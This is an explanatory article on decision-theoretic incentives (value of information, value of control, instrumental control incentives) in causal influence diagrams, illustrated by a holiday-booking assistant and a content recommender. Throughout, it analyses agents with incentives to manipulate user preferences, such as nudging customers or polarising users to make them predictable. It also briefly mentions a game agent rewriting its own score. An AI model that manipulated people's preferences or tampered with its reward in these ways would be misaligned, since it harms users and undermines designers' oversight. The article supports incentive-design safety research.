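# Value of information and value of control over a hidden human preference

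## Learning what a person wants and changing what they want

In decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, value of information is what a decision-maker stands to gain by learning a fact before choosing. Value of control is what it stands to gain by setting that fact itself. Both apply to an AI assistant that works for a person whose preference it cannot see. An assistant planning someone's holiday could ask, "Would you rather spend a week on the coast or in the mountains?" It could also ask, "Would you like the coast, which most people choose in June, or the mountains?" Either question gets a usable answer, but the remark about June may influence that answer. It may also change the preference itself, so that a person who would have been happiest in the mountains now actually wants the coast.

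Suppose the assistant earns a point whenever the person gets the holiday they want. An honest answer raises the score by bringing the assistant's guess closer to the preference, while a nudge raises it by bringing the preference closer to what the assistant was already going to book. (If the wording changes only what the person says, and not what they want, the assistant is worse informed and will lose points.) Both kinds of match earn the same point, so a designer who looks only at the score cannot tell whether the assistant learned the preference or changed it. Below, θ is the hidden preference, θ0 is its value before the assistant's question or other action, and θ1 is its value afterwards. A neutral question leaves θ1 equal to θ0, and a leading question makes θ1 differ from θ0 with some probability.

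People often change their preferences for good reasons. Someone who hears that the mountain hut has no heating may sensibly switch to the coast. But a designer who wanted to reward only the good changes would have to specify which preferences people ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, regard this as hopeless because there may be no defensible ranking of preferences, building one into a system may be unethical, or people may not trust the designers to describe it. They call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, and they would rather give the agent no incentive to steer it.

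Their position also depends on a condition they call stability, which requires that the agent's unintended influence be unlikely to do harm. They hypothesize that political beliefs might be fairly stable in this sense, since most people can think for themselves under pressure from many sides, but they say that proving stability is an open problem.

The worry first became concrete with recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show someone next. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell saying of a system that learns by maximising reward that "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". It is easier to show predictable users things they will click on. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the same connection between predictability and engagement. This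 can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the system is rewarded for clicks and its choices affect the user.

### Utility, policies and hidden variables

Utility is a number that scores an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the person prefers the coast to the mountains, and a match scores 1 and a mismatch 0, then booking the coast has an expected utility of 0.6 and booking the mountains 0.4. A policy is a rule that gives a decision for everything the agent might observe, such as "book whatever the person names". A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Incentive analysis reasons about optimal policies. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that this predicts behaviour imperfectly, but it requires no knowledge of how the agent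 works inside, only the assumption that the agent is smart enough to do what serves its goal.

A hidden variable is one that affects the outcome but that the agent cannot observe when it decides. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives an example in which Alice and Bob both click on articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicks because his friends appear in the cover photos. A recommender that sees only clicks may treat them alike despite their different preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh add a variable for the user's hidden opinions to their model and also write it as θ.

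### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal effect, and its arrows never form a loop. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Its descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows.

Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A brief introduction*, use an example in which an arrow runs from a garden sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. The sprinkler is on 30 per cent of the time. The grass is certain to be green if the sprinkler is on and has a 30 per cent chance of being green if it is off, so it is green 51 per cent of the time. Someone who observes green grass should therefore raise their probability that the sprinkler was on from 30 to about 59 per cent. If someone paints the grass green instead, its colour is no evidence about the sprinkler, and the probability stays at 30 per cent.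 Painting the grass is an intervention, written do(grass = green). Mooij (2018), in *Causality I*, describes an intervention as a change enforced from outside that sets a variable to a value, removes every arrow into that variable and leaves the rest of the system alone. Switching the sprinkler on is also an intervention, but it does affect the other variable, because the grass is then certain to be green.

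Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, state that information can flow in both directions over a causal relationship, whereas influence flows only forwards. For example, green grass is evidence about the sprinkler, but painting the lawn green doesn't turn the sprinkler on. Likewise, a person's answer is evidence about a preference they already had, but nothing the assistant does later can change that earlier preference.

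The diagrams below assume that it is meaningful to set a person's preference, such as their taste in holidays, while leaving everything else about them unchanged. In the discussion under the post by Hammond and colleagues, one reply concedes that talk of interventions presupposes a definite way to measure and to set each variable. It is fairly clear what it means to set a sprinkler, but much less clear what it means to set a preference.

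Some questions need more than a graph with probabilities, because they ask what the same person would have done under other circumstances. A structural causal model handles these by moving all chance into background variables, so that every other variable is an exact function of its parents and its own background variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, the main source for the definitions and theorems in this subject, give a small model with three variables: the posts a system shows (D), the user's opinion (O) and the user's clicks (U). In symbols,

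O = f(D, background of O)

U = g(D, O, background of U)

An intervention on the posts, such as do(D = apolitical), replaces the rule that chose them with a constant and feeds that constant into both functions. The constant can also be fed into only one of them. Suppose the system in fact shows political posts. The model then determines how many clicks those posts would have got from the same user if the user's opinion had been the one that apolitical posts would have produced. Everitt and colleagues call this a nested counterfactual. It isolates the part of the posts' effect that passes through opinion, and they use it to formally define an incentive to influence opinion.

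### The content recommendation diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes make up the agent's score, and chance nodes are everything else. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that the agent sees the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing. A hidden variable is a chance node with no arrow into the decision. The decision node has no function or probabilities of its own until the agent adopts a policy, which turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model.

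The standard example, from the same paper by Everitt and colleagues, is a system that chooses posts for a user. The designers want it to attract clicks by choosing posts that suit the user's interests, not by using polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable. The diagram has five nodes.

| Node | Type | Arrows come in from | Counterpart for the holiday assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
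| Original user opinions | Chance, hidden | (none) | Earlier preference θ0 |
| Model of original opinions | Chance, visible to the system | Original user opinions | What the assistant has on file about the person |
| Posts to show | Decision | Model of original opinions | The wording the assistant chooses |
| Influenced user opinions | Chance, hidden | Original user opinions; posts to show | Later preference θ1 |
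| Clicks | Utility | Posts to show; influenced user opinions | The score |

The arrows lead from the decision to clicks by two paths. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them, and indirectly, through influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a system could use the indirect path to raise its click rate by starting with posts that stir strong feelings, because a more emotional user may be easier to predict. No path leads from the posts to original opinions, because those came first.

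The arrow from the model to the posts relies on a large assumption. As a commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of this line of work, pointed out, it gives the system a fairly accurate picture of what this particular user thought beforehand. Real systems have to infer this from past clicks, usually by pooling many users into groups, which makes it very hard to distinguish a user's opinions before the posts from their opinions after. The diagram is best read as a simplified model of the problem, not a description of any recommender in use.

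Everitt and colleagues note that someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing the graph, although the designers' own choices settle many of them. They also note that a graph doesn't show how large an effect is. The arrow from posts to influenced opinions looks the same whether the posts barely change the user's views or overturn them. Results about graphs therefore usually establish that an incentive exists for some choice of probabilities and payoffs on the graph, in which case we say that the graph admits the incentive.

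### Chains, forks and colliders

Influence is easy to find on a graph by following the arrows forwards. Information is harder to trace because it can also run against the arrows, and what the agent already knows can block it. D-separation is the test for whether one variable can still carry information about another once certain variables are known. To apply it, one breaks every path between the two variables into overlapping groups of three nodes, each of which has one of three possible shapes.

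A **chain** (A → B → C) is open when the middle node is unknown and closed when it is known. Suppose a person's preference affects their answer, and the assistant writes a note for its files from the answer alone. The note is informative about the preference to someone who hasn't seen the answer, but adds nothing for someone who has. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern in a fitness app that recommends how much to eat. The app can see a step count but not physical activity itself, and an estimate of walking distance derived from the step count adds no information about the activity.

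**Fork (A ← B → C).** A taste for quiet places affects both where the person went last year and what they answer today. Last year's booking helps to predict today's answer but does not cause it, so deleting the booking from the files would not change the answer. If the assistant could see the taste itself, the old booking would no longer help to predict the answer, because knowing the middle node closes a fork, as it does a chain. Forks allow behaviour to serve as evidence of a hidden preference.

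In a **collider** (A → B ← C), two arrows meet at the middle node. Here that node is the person's answer, which depends on both their earlier preference and how the assistant worded the question. If the assistant chose its wording without knowing anything about the person, the wording alone gives no information about the preference. Once we know the answer was "the coast", the wording affects what we can infer. That answer is good evidence of a taste for the coast after the neutral question, but weaker evidence after the remark about what most people choose in June, because the remark may explain it. A collider is thus closed until we learn the middle node or any of its descendants, such as the assistant's note about the answer.

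A path is closed if at least one group of three along it is closed. A set of known variables Z d-separates X from Y when every path between X and Y is closed. In that case P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z), so learning Y when Z is already known does not change the probabilities for X. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues cite proofs that this holds whatever probabilities one assigns to the graph. If some path is open, at least one choice of probabilities makes X and Y dependent given Z, but other choices may not.

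In the recommendation diagram, the model of original opinions can be worth consulting to predict clicks, even when the chosen posts are already known. Knowing the posts closes every path that leaves the model through them. The path from the model back to original opinions, then on to influenced opinions and clicks, is open because it has a fork at original opinions and a chain at influenced opinions, and the system has seen neither. Information can flow along this path even though its first step runs against an arrow.

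The system can gather evidence about a person's original opinions but cannot change them, whichever posts it picks. It can use its model of those original opinions to learn about influenced opinions in advance, and it can also change influenced opinions through the posts it picks.

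## How the value of knowing and the value of changing are defined

Decision analysts defined the value of information, and later the value of control, long before anyone applied either idea to AI. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard considered a company bidding for a contract and asked how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal something it doesn't know, such as its competitors' lowest bid. The most it should pay is the value of clairvoyance, an older name for the value of information. In 1990, James Matheson defined the value of control as the most a client should pay a wizard who can make an uncertain variable turn out however the client likes.

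In the earlier holiday example, the person prefers the coast with 60 per cent probability, so the assistant expects to score 0.6 if it books the coast without further help. With a clairvoyant, it would always book the right holiday and score 1, so the clairvoyant is worth 0.4. A wizard who made the person prefer the coast would also raise the score to 1, so the wizard is worth 0.4 too.

The value of knowing and the value of changing are equal here only because a correct booking scores the same for either holiday. Suppose a correctly booked mountain holiday scores only 0.5, perhaps because the travel agency earns less on it. Without help, the assistant still books the coast and expects 0.6. With the clairvoyant, it books whichever holiday the person already prefers, so it scores 1 six times in ten and 0.5 four times in ten. That averages 0.8, so the clairvoyant is now worth only 0.2. The wizard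 can give the person the taste that scores highest, which is now the coast, so the score still rises to 1 and the wizard is still worth 0.4.

The price can't always be measured as a difference between two expected scores, because how much someone is willing to pay can depend on how rich they are. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) avoids this problem by assuming that decision-makers maximise either the total payoff or an exponential function of it. The most they should pay for a change is then exactly the difference it makes to the value of the decision problem.

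### Setting a variable, shaping it and learning it

Shachter and Heckerman also show that "having a variable take its best value" can mean several different things. One of their examples is income tax. The **value of do** is the gain from setting a variable to its best value, whatever would normally have determined it. Someone who can simply choose to pay no tax keeps their whole income. The **value of revelation**, a measure that Howard suggested, is the change in someone's prospects when they learn that the variable has its best value. Someone who learns that they will pay no tax has probably lost their job. Shachter and Heckerman define the **value of control** as the gain from choosing the best rule for how the variable depends on whatever normally determines it. In the tax example, this means choosing the tax rate, which determines how much tax goes with each level of income.

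A preference can have causes too. Suppose a bad knee puts people off the mountains and also makes any holiday less enjoyable. If the assistant learns that someone prefers the coast, it should think they are more likely to have a bad knee, and so expect them to enjoy the trip less. If a wizard gave them a taste for the coast, they would be no more likely to have a bad knee than before. A wizard who controlled the rule linking knees to preferences could make people with bad knees love the coast and everyone else love the mountains.

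Shachter and Heckerman prove that all of these measures are equal when the variable has no parents in the diagram, or when its parents carry no further information about the payoff once the variable is known. The holiday example without the knee satisfies this requirement. When the mountain holiday scores 0.5, learning that the person prefers the coast raises the expected score from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4, which equals the value of the wizard. Learning that they prefer the mountains lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5. The value of clairvoyance averages over the clairvoyant's possible reports, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2, as before.

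The difference between do and control matters most for variables that only carry information. Shachter and Heckerman describe a business that sees a sales forecast before deciding how much stock to order. Forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" would give the business no information about real demand, so the value of do is zero. Changing how the forecast depends on demand could make it more accurate, so the value of control should be positive. If the forecast can take as many values as demand can, control could make it perfect, so the value of controlling it equals the value of clairvoyance about demand. Similarly, there is no value in overwriting the entry in the assistant's file on the person with "coast", but there is value in making the entry track the person's real taste.

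All of this assumes that the wizard changes the target variable and affects everything else only through it. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate what can go wrong with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. Ways of changing a real person's preference usually affect other things directly too. For example, the remark about June might shift someone's taste in holidays and also make them trust the assistant less.

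*Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) treats observing and controlling as two ways of intervening in a decision problem. Both can vary in purity, meaning how free they are of side effects, and in quality. In these terms, an unreliable answer is a low-quality observation of a preference, and a nudge that works half the time is low-quality control over it.

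### Why an agent cannot observe what it is about to change

An agent can observe a variable before deciding only if the decision doesn't affect that variable. Suppose the assistant could see the person's later preference θ1 before writing to them, and its policy was to make the remark about June if and only if θ1 will be "mountains". Suppose also that the person will prefer the coast if the assistant makes the remark and the mountains if it doesn't. If the assistant sees "mountains", it makes the remark and θ1 becomes "coast". If it sees "coast", it leaves the remark out and θ1 remains "mountains". The observation is wrong in both cases, so no value of θ1 is consistent with the policy.

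In a diagram, the contradiction appears as a loop, because an arrow already runs from the decision to θ1 and observing θ1 would require an arrow from θ1 back to the decision. Everitt and colleagues (2019) therefore consider whether the fitness app would gain from seeing how active the user is, but not whether it would gain from seeing how fit the user becomes after following its advice.

The assistant could, without contradiction, observe how this person would react to each message, such as "mountains if left alone, coast if told about June". Shachter and Heckerman treat such a rule as a variable, called a mapping variable. The message determines which part of the rule applies but doesn't change the rule. So it makes sense to put a value on knowing how suggestible someone is, but not on knowing in advance what they will want after the suggestion.

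### Value of information in a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues applied these ideas to causal influence diagrams in *Agent Incentives*. A small example illustrates their definitions. Suppose the agency has only coastal holidays left, and the assistant's only decision is whether to send a plain description of them or add the remark about June.

Judging by the file, there is a 60 per cent chance that the person already prefers the coast. The plain description leaves their preference alone, while the remark makes half of the people who would have preferred the mountains prefer the coast instead. The assistant scores 1 if the person ends up wanting the coast, and loses 0.3 whenever it makes the remark, because some people complain. The plain description therefore has an expected score of 0.6. The remark raises the chance that the person wants the coast to 0.8, but its expected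 score is only 0.5 after the 0.3 penalty, so the optimal policy is to send the plain description.

A variable X has value of information if the agent could do strictly better with an information link from X to its decision D than without one:

V*(without X → D) < V*(with X → D)

V* is the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve. X must not be a descendant of D, because the new link from X to D would then close a loop. Adding or removing the link requires no other change to the model, because the decision node has no function of its own. The definition also covers variables that the agent cannot actually observe.

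If the assistant in the small problem could see the earlier preference θ0, it would send the plain description to anyone who already wanted the coast and score 1. It would make the remark to everyone else, with an expected score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 instead of 0. Its overall expected score would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so θ0 has a value of information of 0.08. The whole gain comes from knowing whom to nudge, so a positive value of information does not guarantee that an agent will use what it learns to serve the person better.

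An agent's decision can depend on a variable even when the value of information about that variable is zero. If the file already held a perfect record of θ0, seeing θ0 itself would add nothing, but the assistant's choice of message would still depend entirely on θ0. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing that variable would change the decision in some circumstances. In one of their examples, a university's grade predictor sees which high school an applicant attended, which is affected by the applicant's race. Learning the applicant's race would not improve the predictions, but every optimal policy can still respond to race through the school.

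### Value of control and soft interventions

To test for value of control, one allows the agent to choose how the variable comes about, as well as its own policy. Let f be the function that normally determines X from its parents and its background variable. X has positive value of control if some replacement function g, taking the same inputs, would let the agent do strictly better:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U with g in place of f]

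π is the agent's policy. Replacing f with g is called a soft intervention. An ordinary intervention such as do(θ0 = coast) is the special case in which g ignores its inputs and always returns the same value. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues match soft interventions with Shachter and Heckerman's interventions on a mapping variable, so the modern definition follows the older "control" rather than the older "do". It therefore counts improvements to a source of information. For instance, the fitness app would gain from new tracker firmware that made the step count more accurate, but not from fixing the step count at one number.

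Both preferences have value of control in the small problem. If the assistant could choose the function for θ1, it would pick one that always gives "coast", send the plain description and score 1 instead of 0.6. It could also score 1 by choosing a function for θ0 that always gives "coast", because the plain description leaves the preference unchanged and θ1 would be "coast" too.

But θ0 came before the message, so the assistant cannot change it. The definition ignores this and gives the agent the wizard's power, then compares the scores. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about the content recommendation diagram, where the original user opinions and the model of them can both have value of control although the choice of posts affects neither. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gain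 from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it.

Value of control can still warn about variables that the diagram shows as out of the agent's reach, because the diagram may be wrong. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues mentions that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make it run arbitrary code, which could in principle let a game-playing agent rewrite its own score. A designer drawing a diagram of that game would probably have left out the arrow from the player's moves to the scoring rule. Likewise, an assistant might find a way to edit its file on the person, even if nobody meant it to have one. This worry doesn't apply to θ0 itself, because a message can't affect something that happened before it.

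### Instrumental control incentives

The 2019 paper called positive value of information an "observation incentive" and positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues objected a year later that these definitions overstate the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour, because they include things the agent cannot bring about. By the 2019 definitions, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of doing so, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even when the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair.

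Carey and colleagues built a narrower definition from two components. They illustrated it with a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. The first component is whether the lecturer would benefit from controlling a variable by magic. The lecturer would benefit from controlling student illness, because it keeps people away from the lecture. The second is whether the lecturer's actual decision can affect the variable. It can affect attendance but not illness. They called the combination a control incentive, and the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues renamed it the instrumental control incentive.

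In the 2021 definition, there is an instrumental control incentive on θ1 if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(θ1(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where o is what the agent has observed, in this case the file, and d is some alternative decision. The left side is a nested counterfactual, like the one about political and apolitical posts, and is easiest to read from the inside out. θ1(d) is the preference that the person would have if the assistant had sent message d. U(θ1(d)) is the score the assistant would get if it sent the message that it actually sends, but the person had the preference that d would have given them. Everitt and colleagues note that the difference between the two sides is what mediation analysis calls a natural indirect effect, here the effect of the message through the preference.

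In the small problem, the optimal policy is to send the plain description, and its expected score is 0.6. Let d be the message with the remark. Then U(θ1(d)) is the score for a plain description, with no deduction for complaints, when the person has the preference that the remark would have produced. Its expected value is 0.8 rather than 0.6, so there is an instrumental control incentive on θ1. No message changes the earlier preference θ0, so θ0(d) is the same as θ0, both sides equal 0.6, and there is no incentive on θ0. The new definition was introduced to exclude this case.

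*Incentives from a causal perspective* gives a more intuitive reading of the formula, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other has all the remaining effects. There is an instrumental control incentive if the first copy affects the agent's utility. In the holiday case, the assistant would send one message that acted only on the person's taste and another that did everything else, including provoking complaints. Giving the agent full control of the variable would instead test for value of control.

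The values in the table are expected scores in the small problem.

| Incentive | Earlier name | Earlier preference θ0 | Later preference θ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observation incentive (2019) | Yes: 0.68 with the observation, 0.6 without | Undefined, because the message affects θ1 |
| Value of control | Intervention incentive (2019) | Yes: 1 with control, 0.6 without | Yes: 1 with control, 0.6 without |
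| Instrumental control incentive | Control incentive (2020) | No: 0.6 on both sides | Yes: 0.8 against 0.6 |

An instrumental control incentive doesn't imply that the agent will exert the influence. In the small problem, the assistant sends the plain description because the deduction for complaints outweighs the gain from extra conversions. If the deduction were only 0.1, the remark would be optimal, with an expected score of 0.7. Switching the first copy of the decision back to the plain description would then lower the score to 0.5, because the assistant would still lose 0.1 for the remark without converting anyone. The definition uses "not equal" instead of "less than", so it covers both an agent that would gain from more influence over the variable and one that already benefits from the influence it has.

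Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention a related test, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that comes closer to intention. The test is whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. With a deduction of 0.3, the assistant would send the plain description either way, so it doesn't intend to influence the person's taste. With a deduction of 0.1, it makes the remark only because of the effect on the person's taste. This test looks more informative than the instrumental control incentive for predicting what a particular system will do, but it requires knowing the sizes of the payoffs.

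The definition also leaves out side effects. A week on the coast might give someone a lasting taste for seafood, and this might happen under every optimal policy, but if that taste doesn't affect the score, there is no instrumental control incentive on it. The absence of the incentive therefore shows only that the agent has nothing to gain by changing a preference, not that the agent won't change it.

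Everitt and colleagues stress that value of control and instrumental control incentives require the arrows in the diagram to be causal, whereas for value of information the diagram only needs to represent the probabilities correctly. They give two diagrams that predict the same probabilities under every policy, but only one has an arrow from the variable X to utility. If X affects utility, only the diagram with the arrow shows that X has value of control and an instrumental control incentive.

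Something similar could easily happen with a preference. Suppose the remark about June always made people want the coast, the plain description always left them wanting the mountains, and scores were higher after the remark. The assistant has an incentive to change the preference if the changed preference raised the scores, but not if people just enjoyed the friendlier message. Records of messages, preferences and scores would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require changing the preference without sending the remark, or sending the remark without changing the preference.

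## What the theorems prove about when the two incentives separate

Calculating a value of information or a value of control requires probabilities and payoffs, but a designer often knows only which variables affect which. For a diagram with one decision, that is enough to work out which variables can have each incentive. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues gave a graphical test for each incentive and proved that no test based on the arrows alone could do better. The tests also identify the diagrams on which an agent could gain from learning a preference but not from changing it, or the reverse.

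### Requisite observations and the minimal reduction

Take again the note that someone wrote from a person's answer alone, and suppose the assistant can see both when it makes the booking. The diagram has these arrows:

- θ0 → answer → note
- answer → booking ← note
- θ0 → score ← booking

Every path from the note to the score passes through the answer or the booking, and the assistant knows both, so all of these paths are closed and the note adds no information about the score. The path answer ← θ0 → score is open because the assistant can't see θ0.

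An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every payoff that the decision can affect. In symbols,

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

where Pa^D stands for the agent's observations, U^D for the utility nodes downstream of the decision D, and ⊥ for d-separation. Any other observation is requisite. The minimal reduction is the graph that remains after deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations. Here it lacks the arrow from the note to the booking but keeps the one from the answer.

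The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a way to run this test by hand. You mark the decision and every observation except the variable under test. You then start from a payoff that the decision can reach and walk backwards along the arrows, without passing through a marked node. At any point you may turn and walk forwards, and if you then meet a marked node, you go backwards again. The variable has an open path to the payoff if you can reach it this way. When the note is under test, the walk goes from the score back to θ0 and forwards to the answer, which is marked, so the walk returns to θ0 and never reaches the note. When the answer is under test, it is unmarked, and the same walk reaches it in two steps.

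### The three criteria and why they are sound

By Theorem 9, if X is not downstream of the decision, a graph admits value of information for X if and only if X would be a requisite observation after adding a link from X to the decision.

The test is sound because, if X is nonrequisite, it is irrelevant to every payoff that the decision affects, given the decision and the other observations. An agent whose optimal policy uses X can therefore always act as if it had observed one fixed value that X could have. It scores as well as before, so it doesn't need the link.

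It is less obvious that the agent can ignore all its nonrequisite observations at once. If the assistant has two identical records of a preference, either one makes the other redundant, but discarding both would lose the information. The graphical test avoids this mistake because each record has its own open path through θ0, so both count as requisite. Everitt and colleagues prove that d-separation never classifies two observations as nonrequisite when each is redundant only because of the other.

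If a hidden variable has value of information, this suggests that the agent will try to infer it from what it can see. Whether the variable has value of information depends on the payoff. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues compares two imaginary universities. In both, gender influences the admission decision through the applicant's choice of department. Gender has no value of information for the university that wants the right number of students in each department, but it can have value of information for the one that covertly wants to skew its intake towards one gender.

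By Theorem 16, a graph admits value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node.

Suppose we replace the function that determines X. In the changed model, some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to a payoff, then X has no effect on the score under that policy, so the agent would have done just as well with the original function.

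Without the reduction, the test would flag too many variables. The full graph contains the directed path note → booking → score, but a better note is worth nothing to an assistant that can ignore notes. Shachter's older graphical test would flag the note because it required only that a variable be upstream of a payoff.

When the path from a variable to the score runs through the decision, as it does for the answer (answer → booking → score), the 2019 paper calls this an incentive for information, because the gain comes from making the answer more accurate. When the path avoids the decision, the paper calls it an incentive for direct control, and a variable can have both kinds of incentive.

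By Theorem 18, a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

The soundness proof follows the nested counterfactual in the definition, which compares the actual score with the score when X alone responds to an alternative decision. The scores are equal if the decision can't reach X, because X doesn't change, or if X can't reach a payoff, because changing X doesn't affect the score. This test doesn't need the minimal reduction, because a path that starts at the decision can't return to it and so never uses an information link.

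Any variable with an instrumental control incentive on some graph therefore also admits value of control there, since the part of the path from the variable to the payoff survives the reduction. In a diagram with one decision, no variable can have both value of information and an instrumental control incentive, because the first requires that the variable not be downstream of the decision and the second requires that it be. Modelling an agent that both learns and changes a preference therefore requires a diagram with separate nodes for θ0 and θ1, or with more than one decision.

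### What completeness adds

If a test is sound, any incentive it rules out is absent for every choice of probabilities and payoffs. If it is complete, any incentive it does not rule out is present for at least one choice. So a designer who wants more reassurance than a complete test gives must supply numbers or change the arrows in the diagram.

To prove that an instrumental control incentive is possible, let the agent choose 0 or 1, let each variable on the path from the decision through X to the score copy the one before it, and let the score equal the last copy. The agent's best choice is 1, and setting X as though the agent had chosen 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. To prove that X can have value of control along a path that avoids the decision, let X normally be 0 and again let the score copy it. Setting X to 1 then raises the score by one point.

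Value of information is harder, because an open path guarantees only that X and the score are dependent for some probabilities, not that learning X would change the best decision. For example, a good mood might add the same amount to someone's rating of either holiday. The rating then depends on the mood, but knowing the mood wouldn't help the assistant choose between the coast and the mountains. According to Everitt and colleagues, an attempted proof by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999 has this gap.

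The original proof uses a payoff that the agent can earn only by decoding a hidden sign. A holiday booking example shows the idea. A colleague phones the customer and, depending on a coin toss, asks either "Do you want the coast?" or "Do you want the mountains?", then records only "yes" or "no". The assistant sees only this record when it books. The arrows are θ0 → record ← question, record → booking, and θ0 → score ← booking.

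The record alone doesn't help the assistant, because a "yes" has probability one half whichever holiday the person prefers. The assistant therefore books the coast as before and scores 0.6. If it also learns which question the colleague asked, it can read the record correctly and score 1. The question therefore has a value of information of 0.4, even though a coin toss determined it, independently of the person's taste. On the graph, the path question → record ← θ0 → score is open because the assistant sees the record, which is a collider. The general proof chains together as many of these colliders as the path contains. Each one reveals only whether two hidden signs match, so without X the agent can't work out the sign it needs.

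### A preference that feeds directly into the score

The simplest diagram for the holiday problem is

θ0 → score ← booking

The arrow from θ0 to the score has no intermediate node, so nothing the assistant observes can block it. The arrow is also a directed path that avoids the decision. So if a preference feeds directly into a payoff that the decision affects, and the decision doesn't affect the preference, the graph admits both value of information and value of control for that preference. In the original holiday example, both values were 0.4. More observations can reduce the value of information, but on this graph they can't rule it out.

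The first separation appears in the same diagram, where θ0 has both value of information and value of control but no instrumental control incentive, because there is no path from the booking to θ0. In the content recommender, there are instrumental control incentives on influenced opinions and on clicks, since a path from the posts leads to clicks, but there is none on original opinions.

For value of control and an instrumental control incentive to fall on the same preference, the decision must come first:

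message → θ1 → score

Here value of information is undefined, and Theorems 16 and 18 both apply to θ1.

### Control without information

An agent can gain from a different preference without gaining from knowledge of the present one. This happens if the preference matters only through something that the agent already sees. Suppose the agency scores the assistant on fulfilling the customer's written request:

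- θ0 → request → score
- request → booking → score

Once the assistant sees the request, the chain from θ0 to the score is blocked, so θ0 has no value of information. But the directed path θ0 → request → score avoids the decision and remains after the reduction, so the graph admits value of control. Suppose again that a correctly booked mountain holiday scores only 0.5, and that people always request what they prefer. The assistant then averages 0.8, as it did with the clairvoyant, so learning θ0 adds nothing. A wizard who made everyone prefer the coast would raise the average to 1, so θ0 has a value of control of 0.2. If all correct bookings scored the same, the assistant would already have a perfect score and the value of control would be zero, even though the graph is the same.

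The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues has a similar case involving the designer of a fitness tracker. If the app knows the tracker's firmware completely, more information about the designer is useless. But a better designer would have produced a better tracker, which would have given the app more accurate step counts. In the holiday example, the designer corresponds to the person who wrote a questionnaire that the assistant can read in full. The assistant doesn't need to know who wrote it, but would have gained from a better writer. In both cases an observation closes the information path, as the request does. The gain from control differs, because here control raises the payoff by giving the agent better information for its decision, while with the request it raises the payoff by getting customers to ask for something more profitable.

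Control without information can also arise when the preference feeds a payoff that the decision doesn't affect:

- train → punctuality score
- θ0 → bonus

Suppose the assistant chooses only which train to book and loses points if the train is late. The agency also gives it a bonus point whenever a customer prefers the coast, whichever train it books. Under Theorem 9, only payoffs downstream of the decision matter, so the customer's preference, θ0, has no value of information. Being able to set θ0 would raise the chance of a bonus from 0.6 to 1, so θ0 has a value of control of 0.4.

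This result depends on drawing the payoff as two nodes. If the designer merges punctuality and the bonus into one score, both θ0 and the train point into it, and the graph admits value of information for θ0. The actual value of information is still zero if the two parts add up, but the merged diagram no longer shows that they do. Splitting a payoff into separate nodes, where this is valid, makes the test more informative.

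### Information without control

The reverse case needs a by-product of the preference that doesn't itself affect the score. Suppose people who prefer the mountains tend to like films about climbing, and the assistant doesn't know who likes them:

opinion of films ← θ0 → score ← booking

The fork at θ0 is open, so the opinion admits value of information. No directed path leads from the opinion to the score, so it has no value of control. Suppose 90 per cent of people who prefer the mountains like climbing films, against 20 per cent of those who prefer the coast. An assistant that knew the opinion would book the mountains for people who like the films and the coast for everyone else. It would be right for the 36 per cent of customers who like the films and prefer the mountains, and for the 48 per cent who don't like them and prefer the coast. Its score would be 0.84, instead of 0.6 without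 knowing the opinion. Persuading everyone to love climbing films would change neither their taste in holidays nor the score.

The matching example in the 2019 paper is dirty gym clothes. Some kinds of exercise dirty them, so the app would learn something about a person's activity by seeing them, especially if the person takes the tracker off in the gym. But dirtying the clothes some other way wouldn't make the person fitter.

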